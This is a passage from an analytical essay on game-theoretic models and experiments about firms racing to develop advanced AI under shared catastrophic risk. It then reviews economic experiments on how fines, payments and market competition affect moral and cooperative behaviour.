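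The numbers are also uncertain. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. That is enough to make the game a stag hunt if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but not if it is twice as bad. One reader replied that a leader who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age might value winning very highly. The type of game may therefore depend on what a few people hope to gain from AI.

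*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, by contrast, that when the winner takes everything, players race however large the catastrophe would be. In the worked example, this is true only if there is no limit to how bad losing is. The paper comes close to assuming this when it describes countries that see coming second as infinitely bad. If the harm from losing is fixed, a large enough disaster makes care worthwhile. When losing is very bad, the disaster has to be more than three times as bad as losing before a firm will be careful, even if its rival is careful. Extinction would surely meet that test for most people, but a leader who expected his country's defeat to be permanent might disagree.

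*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. Decisive new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear when the model also includes existential risks that both countries share.

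### Repeated play and the final winner

Taylor's argument about repeated play applies here, so firms can be careful even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms play the game with *D* = 200 every year and can carry on after a disaster. Each firm is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A firm that cheats gains 10 in the first year, getting 60 instead of 50, but loses 30 in every later year, getting 20 instead of 50.

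If a firm values each year at a fraction *w* of the year before, all later years together are worth *w*/(1 − *w*) times the first year. A firm gains nothing by cheating if 10 is no more than 30*w*/(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be at least 10/40, or 25%, so a firm does not have to be very patient.

The weight on the future, *w*, depends on both patience and the chance of another round. If a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that this year's winner will be too far ahead for anyone to catch, *w* cannot be more than 20% and the agreement fails. The agreement also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both firms go fast in it. They therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Askell and colleagues therefore thought cooperation would be easier if AI development were a race without an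 end, and harder if one sudden advance settled it.

Punishment is also dangerous. In the example, carrying out the threat that keeps both firms careful would mean a 15% risk of disaster every year, and people outside the firms would bear much of the harm.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no final winner, in which two firms can respond to each other at any moment. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than full speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits, and a wider gap can make it more likely. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

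The outcome depends on how great the danger is. When it is low, both firms race and earn more than if both slowed down, so they face no dilemma, even though the danger may be serious for everyone else. At intermediate levels, either both racing or both slowing down can last, as in a stag hunt, and both firms would prefer that both slow down. When the danger is high, racing cannot last, because the leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept going.

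In the simplest version, where the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, comparing growth rates gives the boundaries. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress, with full speed equal to 1. Let a firm's own progress raise its profit at rate *a* and its rival's progress lower it at rate *b*. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), so pacing can last only if the danger is at least that great. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in growth, so racing can last until the danger exceeds that amount. With *g* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

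Fudenberg and Koh's model has no range in which both firms would prefer to slow down but cannot. In the worked example, a firm that cheats gains 10 before its rival reacts. The firms in their model see each other's progress immediately, so cheating brings no such gain.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that hide their progress by keeping new models private for a fixed period. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that cheats in secret for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. They suggested that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the non-profit METR, could shorten that period. When the danger is low, firms race no matter how open they are.

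### Close rivals and crowded races

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, a game with a single round. Several teams each have some level of capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

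Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2. It will do this if winning that way is worth more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. So the leader stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than 0.2/*e*. With enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If the lead grows to 0.5 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

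A long lead therefore makes a firm more careful in this model, as one would expect if competitive pressure causes firms to neglect safety. Additional teams increase the danger because they shorten the average lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Surprisingly, teams in the *Racing to the precipice* model take greater risks when they know more about each other. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, that public information is usually less dangerous than private information, except in races where a small advantage is decisive. Teams may learn that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile, though they cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. These results are consistent with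 Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms use what they know about each other to catch cheats. Openness seems more useful when firms can use it to check that others are keeping an agreement.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more firms make a race more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. A firm with no rivals gains nothing by spending more on speed. With two equal firms, a firm that spends enough extra on speed to raise the industry's total by 1% increases its chance of winning by 0.5 percentage points. With ten, the increase is 0.9 points. So as the number of firms grows, they move resources from safety to speed.

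When the number of firms passes a critical threshold, they race even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. In the worked example, when *D* is 400, two fast firms expect −10 each, which is worse than if nobody built the system. But a firm that quits while its rival stays fast expects −40, because it still faces a 10% risk and has given up the prize. With only two firms, the remaining one would have no rival and could slow down, so the argument fits a crowded industry better, where the other firms would keep racing. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn about AI and build it anyway, though ordinary ambition would also explain it.

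Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The main danger comes from having two players instead of one. Additional players reduce recklessness, probably because each player's chance of the prize shrinks as others join, so it gains less by risking its own survival. The effect of more competitors therefore depends on a model's assumptions about the race, and it would be rash to base a merger policy on one model.

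Polborn also found that all players choose the same level of activity, and that only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. If he is right, persuading most companies to care more about safety would achieve little while one careless rival remained.

### Why one firm's restraint may not be enough

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to measure how much of the problem comes from each firm bearing only part of the harm and how much from competition for the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories while AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and a disaster at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

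Gan calculated how much danger a month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept the delay. He measured danger as a hazard, which for small amounts is roughly the percentage chance of a disaster. Laboratories following a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would accept a month of delay that removes 0.25 points. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points: 0.25 because it is paid a month later, 0.5 because it ignores the two thirds of the added danger that fall on the others, and 7.5 because delay gives its rivals a better chance of the prize.

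In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. If the prize did not depend on speed, the chance of disaster would be 12%. If each laboratory counted all the danger it added but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Competition for the prize therefore adds more risk than the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they add, but both are needed to produce a race as fast as the one in the scenario.

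These figures are illustrative, and the comparison between the two forces is more informative than the exact risks. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories raced as fast as he had assumed. The common rule also cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, nearly stopping it.

Gan found that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint by all of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful. In their model, when one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors can slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, if one of two laboratories holds back, the other always slows down a little. With three laboratories, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory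 would have without it, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. A promise to hold back therefore seems most likely to help when there are few competitors and they believe it.

Safety spending alone doesn't remove the competitive pressure. When Gan made every laboratory raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories also raised the share used for research from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed.

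He also found that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes, and it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Still, the result illustrates that a secret is valuable to a firm partly because it provides a lead.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues considered other remedies. Consolidation into fewer, larger firms can reduce the pressure to be fast, though it would also leave customers with fewer suppliers. Limits on resources such as computing power always delay the arrival of AGI, but they reduce the risk of disaster only when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Nobody knows whether the number of frontier developers today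 is above or below the critical number, so a cap on computing power could make disaster more or less likely.

The last remedy is a public project that puts safety first. According to the Harris School's account, it could lead private firms to be more cautious, even though adding a competitor might be expected to make things worse. The project would need a real chance of winning, and a government that feared a foreign rival might not keep it cautious for long.

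### What people did in a simulated race

In all these models, firms calculate their best choices, but real managers may not. Evolutionary models replace calculation with imitation. Players start with various simple strategies, and occasionally one player compares its earnings with another's. The more the other player has earned, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Successful strategies spread this way, even if nobody understands why they succeed.

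The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have applied such models to AI races since 2020 to study how rewards, penalties and voluntary commitments affect the spread of unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) combines a model of this kind with a test with human players.

They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose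 everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, and proportionally lower for one who had sometimes chosen safe development.

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, this game would change with the risk much as the worked example changes with *D*. With a maximum risk below about 13%, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Between about 13% and 52%, two safe players do better, but each gains by being unsafe. Between about 52% and 92%, the best choice is to do what the other player does, and above 92% it is to be safe.

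Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model also includes players who start with either a safe or an unsafe choice and then copy their opponent's last move. When selection is strong, players who are always unsafe do best at a risk of 10%, those who start unsafe and then copy do best at 60%, and those who start safe and then copy do best at 90%. Players who are always safe never do best, because an opponent can get permanently half a step ahead of them, at little risk, by making a single unsafe move at the start.

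Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to make more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they played.

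The researchers then added the 10% group, in which the figure was 64%. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large. However, the researchers recruited that group later, and about 70% of its members were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other differences, they found no clear effect of the risk level.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This looks like conditional cooperation, but some pairs may have been bolder than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for these differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

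The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind drives unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just played unsafe, the estimates suggested that they were more likely to do so again if they were ahead. The researchers caution that none of these associations proves that one move caused the next. The results suggest that people watch their rivals in a race, but they are weaker evidence on whether leaders play more safely or players who are behind take more risks.

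A more basic difference from the dangers of AI is that a player's unsafe choices in this game endangered only that player's own earnings, and only if the player won or tied. In the 90% version of the model, the strategy of starting safe and then copying succeeds partly because it leaves a player half a step behind an unsafe opponent, and whoever loses the race is safe from a setback. Coming second would not protect anyone in a disaster like the one in the worked example.

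The participants therefore never had to decide whether to endanger someone else, or whether to slow down because a rival was endangering them. If one player's setback had wiped out both players' earnings, a careful player would have had a reason to fear a fast opponent as well as a reason to keep up. The participants also played as individuals for a few pounds, without shareholders, staff or a reputation to protect. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that they would race when a disaster would harm them all.

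## Experiments on payments, fines and trade

In the AI race experiment, everyone competed from the first round, so the results could not show whether competition had changed the players. To test for such an effect, researchers can randomly assign people to two groups and add a payment, a fine or a market to only one of them. Any large difference in how the groups then behave comes from the addition. Titmuss and Arrow had almost no evidence of this kind when they disagreed about paying for blood. Economists have collected a good deal since, and it does not clearly support either of them.

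### A fine for late parents

The best-known of these experiments took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents came late. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

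Before the fine, the six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. While the fine was in force, they averaged 16. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and over the next four weeks the average was 19. At the centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini thought the fine might have taught parents that the penalty for lateness was mild. The contract gave the closing time but did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late had reason to fear that the owner would eventually expel the child. From the fine, parents could infer that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour. Removing the fine could not make them afraid again. If this is what happened, the parents' concern for the teachers did not change.

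Alternatively, the fine may have changed what lateness meant. Parents had perhaps seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy as often as they liked. This is the kind of corruption that worries Sandel. But it doesn't by itself explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to assume that once people see something as a commodity, they keep seeing it that way. They concluded that they could not tell from their data which of the two accounts was right.

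The difference matters to anyone who sets penalties. Suppose a regulator fines AI companies $100,000 for publishing a safety report late. If the companies had feared losing their licence, they would learn that the penalty is milder than they thought, and the regulator could correct this by threatening a harsher one. But if the fine persuaded managers that publishing on time is optional, a harsher threat would get the reports in on time without restoring anyone's sense of duty.

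A French town got the opposite result from Haifa. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Parents had helped design the scheme in a working group. The town justified the fines by the trouble lateness caused staff, since the overtime cost only about €9,000 a year. The fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child.

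The Haifa parents may have stopped believing in the threat of exclusion, and the working group in Asnières may have kept punctuality a matter of respect for the staff. The town introduced these measures together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. Deschamps and Pénin also had no centres without a fine for comparison. Lateness had been rare in Asnières from the start, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with nearly 5% in Haifa. Most parents in Asnières seem to have already thought it wrong to be late, and the fine may have reinforced that belief.

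### Payments for civic duties

Titmuss was concerned with rewards for doing good, which might work differently from fines. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee took up his idea in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), surveying Swiss residents on whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents would accept it without payment, but only 24.6% would once the question included compensation. In a second survey of 206 residents, the figure fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the payment made no difference.

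By Arrow's reasoning, this should not happen, since anyone who would accept the site for nothing should also accept it with payment. The residents were probably not holding out for a better price, because larger offers would then have won more of them over. Some may have been ready to accept the site as a duty to the country and seen the money as a bribe. Others may have inferred that a government offering thousands of dollars per person must know the site to be dangerous, which is sensible and involves no loss of public spirit. The residents were also only answering a questionnaire, and received neither the money nor the waste.

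In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim with real decisions. They invited students at Gothenburg University in Sweden to take the health check that new blood donors must pass. They offered some students nothing, others 50 kronor (about $7), and a third group the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to a children's cancer charity. Of the 262 students in the analysis, 43% of those offered nothing agreed to the check, compared with 33% of those offered 50 kronor and 44% of those who could give the money to charity. These differences could have arisen by chance.

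Among women, however, the share who agreed fell from 52% to 30% with a payment and was 53% with the charity option, while about a third of the men agreed in every group. Mellström and Johannesson interpret this as support for Titmuss among women only, but the evidence is thin. Each group had about 50 women, so the fall amounts to about 11 people, and the researchers had not set out to compare the sexes. After they controlled for the students' field of study, the fall among women just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

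The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim ran a much larger study with the American Red Cross, offering people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood at particular drives. People who knew about the cards were more likely to donate, and more valuable cards increased donations more. Part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby. In a 2013 review in *Science*, they found that nearly all the rewards tested in other field studies had raised donations.

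Titmuss had also predicted that payment would bring in worse blood. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), a blog post on the gift-card research, reports that the economists found no decline in quality. They did find one case of crowding out, in which donors who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again. Unlike donors who come because of a card, these donors had not chosen an exchange, and they may have felt that the card turned their gift into a sale.

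The Swedish and American results need not conflict. The Red Cross recruited the general public, many of whom had given before, while Mellström and Johannesson recruited only students who were not yet donors. A gift card also looks more like a thank-you present than cash does, which would fit Brennan and Jaworski's argument that the form of a payment can determine how people interpret it. The American evidence deserves more weight for policy because it comes from real blood drives and far more people. The effect Titmuss described seems possible but not typical when a blood service offers a modest reward.

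*Do Market Incentives Crowd Out Charitable Giving?* describes laboratory experiments in a setting resembling organ donation after death. Market incentives increased the supply, as Arrow would have expected, but they disproportionately influenced poorer participants. This supports Sandel's complaint about fairness, even though a price did not drive out giving overall.

### Incentives at work

Economists often study goodwill through employment because no contract can list everything an employer wants. In a gift-exchange game, one participant plays an employer who offers a wage, and another plays a worker who can refuse it or accept it and choose how hard to work. Working harder lowers the worker's earnings but raises the employer's by more. A selfish worker would take the wage and do the minimum, but many participants work harder when the wage is higher.

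In *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation?*, Fehr and Gächter let employers add incentives to workers' contracts. Voluntary cooperation fell so much that employers and workers together earned less than they did without incentives. Employers still preferred incentives because they kept a much larger share of the smaller total. A firm may therefore keep using a pay scheme that reduces voluntary cooperation, because the people who choose the scheme profit from it.

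*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments with 500 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. An early version of the paper, *The Roles of Incentives and Voluntary Cooperation for Contractual Compliance*, circulated in 2011, so the data are older than the 2025 date suggests. Workers chose an effort between 1 and 20. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35, and each unit after the first cost the worker 7, so their combined earnings were highest when the worker chose 20.

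In some rounds, employers could also attach a fine or a bonus of up to 80 to the effort they asked for. An effort of 12 costs the worker 11 × 7 = 77, which is less than a fine of 80, but an effort of 13 costs 84. A selfish worker would therefore choose an effort of 12 at most, and anything higher depended on goodwill. Fines and bonuses had about the same effect, so Gächter and colleagues combined the results. The table gives the average effort when participants met a new partner in every round.

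| Type of contract | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage only throughout | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Fine or bonus, then wage only | 6.3 | 1.8 | (no third part) |
| Wage only, then fine or bonus, then wage only | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

Incentives raised effort by 1.8 while they were in place but lowered it by 2.4 after they were removed. Over twenty rounds, employers who began with incentives got slightly less effort than those who paid only a wage throughout. The drop after removal seemed smaller among people who had started with ten rounds of plain wages. Their final figure of 3.0 is lower than 4.1, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

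Other participants kept the same partner for all thirty rounds, and they worked much harder. Adding fines and bonuses in the middle ten rounds did not clearly increase their effort. In the last ten rounds, these pairs' effort averaged about 12.5, the same as at the start, while pairs who had never had incentives had climbed to 16.9. The pairs given incentives therefore had about a quarter less money to share. It seems that while the incentives were in force, the other pairs had gone on learning to trust each other.

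Gächter and colleagues then asked whether the workers or the employers had changed. After the incentives ended, more workers did the bare minimum at any given wage, but those who did more responded to a higher wage about as strongly as people who had never had incentives. Effort fell mostly because employers offered lower wages than before. Someone who saw only the fall in effort might have blamed it on selfish workers.

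### Why an incentive can backfire

Bowles also suggested that these results may occur because people read a message into an incentive, as the Haifa parents may have done. Payments can also affect what other people think of the person who takes them. Mellström and Johannesson cite the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who suggested in 2006 that people do good partly to show others that they are generous. A payment makes this harder, because onlookers cannot tell the generous from those who want the cash. The charity option solves that problem, and 29 of the 39 students who agreed to the health check under it donated the money.

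Another explanation is that an incentive makes selfishness seem acceptable. Most people would feel guilty about bringing the cheapest sandwich to a friend's picnic, but hardly anyone feels guilty about buying the cheapest one in a shop. A payment may lead people to act as they would in a shop, even among friends. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students a flat fee for taking an IQ test and promised some of them extra money for each correct answer. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than those offered only the flat fee.

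Performance recovered when the payment was larger. This suggests that the harm comes from mentioning money at all, while the benefit grows with the amount. Small incentives would then be the riskiest, and a regulator might do better with either a large penalty or none. However, in the Swiss survey, larger offers did no better than small ones.

People may also resent an incentive as a threat to their autonomy. Gächter and colleagues call this "control aversion" and cite work by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, who found in 2006 that setting a minimum standard could reduce workers' performance. If workers were purely selfish, a minimum should never have this effect, since those who already exceed it lose nothing. Control aversion implies that it matters who makes a rule, and the parents in Asnières had helped to make theirs. AI companies might likewise follow safety rules more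 willingly if they helped to write them, though they would also have a chance to write weak ones.

These explanations overlap, and most of the experiments fit more than one of them. They also allow for crowding in as well as crowding out, and Frey and Jegen (2000) found convincing evidence of both in *Motivation Crowding Theory*. Anyone who adds an incentive cannot be sure how people will interpret it, so it is wise to test it on a small scale first.

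### Trade that harms an outsider

In all these studies, someone attached money to an act. A market also involves features such as bargaining, rivals and a partner who shares the responsibility. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether these features make people more willing to harm a third party, in this case a mouse. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them.

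In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse, and about 46% took the money. In the market version, a seller had a mouse and a buyer had €20. If they agreed on a price, the seller received it, the buyer kept the rest, and the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the share was about 76%. Falk and Szech suggested that traders can share the guilt with a partner, and that seeing others trade makes it look acceptable.

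Another difference between the groups was that the people outside the market decided once, while the traders had ten rounds in which to give in. Someone with fixed values who gives in to temptation one time in ten has a 65% chance of giving in at least once over ten rounds. People may also stop paying attention to a moral question they have already answered several times.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the gap in moral restraint that Falk and Szech had found between traders and people who decided once on their own. When they also let people outside the market decide repeatedly, those people's moral restraint declined too. They concluded that the original experiment had mostly measured the effect of repetition, and that trading itself did not explain the gap.

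This is a serious objection to the claim that bargaining corrupts people. It is less reassuring about real companies, whose managers face the same temptations every quarter, but repetition is just as common in armies, hospitals and government offices. If Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir are right, moving a decision out of the market will not protect it, and it would help more to have people make important moral choices once, in advance, and bind themselves to them.

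Markets can also give buyers a way to act on their principles. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, describes a laboratory market in which sellers could make a product cheaply in a way that harmed an outsider, or pay more to avoid the harm. Many Swiss buyers paid extra for the harmless product, and they continued to do so when the researchers increased competition among the sellers. Amodei hopes for roughly this when he talks of a race to the top on safety.

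The researchers also compared Switzerland with China, and *Market Interaction and Efficient Cooperation* (Brandts and Riedl, 2016) summarises the results. In both countries, participants showed less concern for the outsider in a market than in a non-market setting. The Swiss and Chinese participants were equally considerate in the non-market setting, but the Chinese participants were less considerate than the Swiss in the market. People may learn separate ideas of what is acceptable in business, and these ideas can differ between countries whose people are equally kind in other settings. A market of this sort reduces concern for outsiders without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on the customers.

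### Competing first and cooperating afterwards

Experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally had given mixed results. To try to settle the question, a large group of researchers, including Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson, invited other teams to propose experiments for *Competition and moral behavior* (PNAS, 2023). They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants.

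Across the experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who competed and one who did not, the competitor would behave better about 47 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Few people would notice this difference in daily life.

The results also varied between designs by much more than chance would produce. Each design had about 400 participants, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that the true effects varied by about 0.16, or 1.6 times the average standard error. If the effects follow a bell curve, between a quarter and a third of reasonable designs would show competition making people behave better. Sound experiments can therefore support either the claim that markets corrupt people or the claim that they improve them.

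Brandts and Riedl mention examples of both kinds. Buser and Dreber (2016) paid online workers either for each task they finished or through a contest, and those who had been in a contest cooperated less afterwards. Chen (2011) made a similar comparison and found that competition increased giving to charity. In an experiment by Huck and colleagues (2012), buyers had to trust sellers who could cheat them on quality. Letting buyers choose their seller, instead of assigning one at random, raised the share of possible gains achieved from 30% to over 80%. Smith would have expected this, since a seller who cheats then loses customers.

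The results may be mixed partly because it matters whom people have competed against. Brandts and Riedl tested this in an experiment at the University of Valencia in Spain. They put participants into markets with three sellers and five buyers. In each round the sellers had six units to sell between them and the buyers wanted ten, so the buyers had to outbid each other. A unit was worth 100 to a buyer and cost a seller 10. The price soon rose to 95, the highest the rules allowed. After 18 rounds, sellers had earned about 2,670 points on average and buyers about 340.

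Participants then played a cooperation game in fixed pairs. In each round, both partners received 50 points and decided how many to put into a joint account, which paid each of them 0.9 points for every point contributed. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.1 points and gives the partner 0.9. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 90 points, compared with 50 if neither contributes. The pairs played six rounds and then, to their surprise, another twelve.

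Some people had a partner from their own market, and others had a partner from a different one. To separate the effect of competing from the effect of being richer or poorer, Brandts and Riedl had other participants skip the market and receive similar earnings as a lump sum. In the first six rounds, these participants contributed about 31 of their 50 points, while people with a partner from their own market contributed 23. In the later twelve rounds, the two groups contributed 33 and 22. People with a partner from a different market contributed about as much as those who had not traded.

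Buyers who had bid against each other cooperated particularly poorly. They contributed 22 points in the first game, compared with 34 for equivalent pairs without a market. A buyer and a seller from the same market cooperated about as well as people who had never traded. Sellers from different markets, who had all done well without competing against each other, at first contributed more than similar pairs without a market (35 points compared with 24), but the difference later faded.

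The market mostly damaged relations between direct rivals rather than making people selfish towards everyone, even though the bidding was anonymous and rivals learned only that they had been on the same side of the same market. This agrees with Hirschman's point that the ties trade creates do not extend to competitors. The finding rests on only 14 separate markets, and in one version of the analysis the gap in the first six rounds narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though the gap in later rounds is clearer.

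The experiment also differs from a safety pact between AI companies in that the participants had finished competing when they began to cooperate, and their contributions had nothing to do with what they had bid for. AI companies would have to cooperate on the same thing they compete over, while still competing. That is probably harder, although managers who have dealt with each other for years may know more about whom to trust than two students who have never spoken.

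Cooperation can become a habit too. Brandts and Riedl cite an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand (2015) in which some people played a repeated game that rewarded cooperation. Afterwards, they were more generous and trusting in single encounters than people who had played a game that discouraged cooperation. This is close to Ricard's view that merchants who need to be honest become honest. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a market that rewards people for keeping promises could improve their conduct elsewhere, and one that rewards breaking them could worsen it.

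### From students to companies

These experiments provide the best evidence that payments, fines and competition can change how people behave, because chance decided who experienced them. But they were short, with the Haifa study lasting twenty weeks and a market session in Valencia about two hours. An effect that is small after two hours might fade by evening or build up over a twenty-year career in a competitive business.

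Studies of working people can cover longer periods, but they lack random assignment. Brandts and Riedl describe a study by Carpenter and Seki (2006) in a Japanese fishing community, where fishermen and traders, who faced more competition at work, cooperated less in an experimental game than staff who faced little. Years of competition may have made them less cooperative, or less cooperative people may prefer those jobs.

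The results are also hard to apply to companies, because managers answer to investors and may lose their jobs if they repeatedly turn down profitable business. A student who refused to trade in Falk and Szech's experiment lost a few euros and could still take part in the next round. Because traders stayed in the laboratory markets whatever they earned, the experiment could not measure the effects of competitive pressure over time.

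In Falk and Szech's mouse experiment, a seller's refusal also saved the mouse for certain, so sellers could not argue that a rival would do the harm anyway. The experiment may therefore understate how far competition weakens restraint among AI companies. It may also overstate the effect, because companies have lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider, which anonymous participants do not.

The findings on incentives probably apply best to the people inside a company. A chief executive might respond to the threat of a large fine much as a selfish player would, by calculating whether the risk is worth taking, but the engineers who notice a fault in a model are more like the workers in St. Gallen, whose best efforts depended on goodwill.

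## Comparisons of societies with more and less market trade

Researchers cannot assign children to grow up in a trading town or a hunting camp, so they have had people in very different societies play the same few games for real money, to see whether those who live by trade treat strangers better or worse. In most of the studies the traders are more generous, contrary to what we would expect if Hirsch was right that markets wear away the virtues they depend on.

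In the ultimatum game, one player receives some money, say $100, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money that way, but if not, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same, except that the second player cannot refuse.

A purely selfish person would offer $1 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. The players never learn each other's identities and play only once, so generosity cannot improve their reputations. Ricard's argument about habit therefore gives a reason to expect generous offers here, but Smith's argument about reputation does not.

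### Sharing games in small societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on games that twelve field researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. The stake was about a day's wage. Three of the societies lived by foraging and six by slash-and-burn farming.

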